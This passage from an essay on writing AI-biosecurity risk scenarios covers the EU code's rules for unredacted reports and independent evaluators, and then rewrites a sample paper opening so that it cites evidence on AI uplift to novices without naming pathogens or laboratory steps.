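Withholding details makes it easier to exaggerate. If an author claims that a chatbot supplied a crucial step but won't identify it, readers can't check that the step was crucial or correct. An honest author may also make a mistake that any specialist would have caught if the details had been published.

The usual approach is to show the full version to only a few people. Under the EU's code, companies must give the AI Office an unredacted report, unless national security law requires redactions. The report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder for companies to show only the most flattering ones. Companies publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or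 reveal commercial secrets.

The code also requires tests by outside evaluators who are financially independent of the company. Where appropriate, they receive the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the code suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most tests. A company can go without outside evaluators if it can't find anyone qualified after a proper search, or if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed. When outsiders study a model after its release, the company normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days.

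That last rule matters because none of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues rated had promised in its policy not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. An evaluator who needs a company's permission to publish can't do much to reassure the public.

In a survey of experts reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62% and 87% agreed, depending on the type of risk, that independent audits before release would effectively reduce that risk. Of those surveyed, 98% thought such audits were technically feasible. These are opinions about a proposal, so they don't show how often auditors would catch a mistake.

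An evaluator may also confirm that a model gives dangerous answers without considering whether anyone would use them as the scenario describes, so someone has to review the scenario too. Academic authors don't report to the AI Office, but a journal could let two or three specialists read the full scenario in confidence and then publish their conclusions. Readers would have to trust the specialists only about whether the technical steps would work. The author can still publish the baseline, the assumptions about the attacker and the reasons for thinking the research would help, for anyone to dispute.

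### Rewriting the sample opening

The invented sample opening moved from what chatbots know about biology, to an untrained person making a pathogen, to an urgent need for models that refuse. A version that keeps to the current evidence might read as follows:

> On a written test about problems in virology experiments, the latest language models score more than twice as high as expert virologists. In one study, AI also raised novices' accuracy on difficult computer-based biology questions and tasks from about 5% to over 17%. It is unclear whether AI helps novices in a laboratory. In a trial with 153 novices and models from mid-2025, 5.2% of those with AI completed three tasks related to making a virus, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The trial was too small to rule out that AI more than doubles the chance of success, and newer models avoid some of the errors that misled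 participants. Our hypothetical user is a science graduate who has access to a laboratory, wants to recreate a known pathogen, and asks a company's chatbot to plan the work. We do not know how many such people exist or how often they would succeed. We test whether a model can refuse their requests, however they word them, without refusing honest biologists. Refusals would not stop someone who used an unprotected model or found the same help elsewhere.

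In a real paper, each result would need a citation. The new first sentence replaces a general impression with a test result that readers can look up, though that result still measures only models' knowledge.

The figures for novices add a comparison with people who lacked AI, which was missing from the original. They are accuracies rather than the study's odds ratio, which the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* presents as "4.16 times more accurate".

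The laboratory trial fills the largest gap in the original scenario, which left readers to assume that good answers lead to a finished pathogen. The review advises against comparing uplift directly between written tests, computer tasks and laboratory work, so the new version reports them separately. The new version also mentions newer models because the trial's results may already understate what AI can do. The review cites an analysis that argues such trials understate the risk and found that current models can accurately guide a user through recreating a known virus. That finding doesn't show how many novices could follow the guidance.

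The attacker is now a science graduate with a laboratory, because that is closer to the people in the trial and the novices in company thresholds. The review suggests that people with some training may gain more from AI than complete beginners, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The pathogen is a "known" one because, according to the review, no published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish and confirmed in the laboratory that it works.

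The word "hypothetical" now appears next to the graduate, so anyone who copies the story will copy the word too. The sentence about what "we do not know" replaces "urgently". An author who wants to argue for urgency could cite expert forecasts, but should give the range as well as the median because the experts disagree widely.

The last two sentences connect the scenario to the research. The proposed method addresses the situation in the story because a company's chatbot can refuse this graduate. The author also admits which attackers the method would miss. The scenario includes honest biologists because a model that refused every question about viruses would pass the original's test but be useless to them.

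The new version doesn't name the pathogen, the three laboratory tasks or the errors that newer models avoid. Readers don't need any of these to judge the argument, and they can find the tasks in the published trial.

It is also almost four times as long as the original and much less gripping. An author who had to shorten it could start by cutting the first sentence, since a model's own test score is the weakest evidence of what a novice could do with its help.
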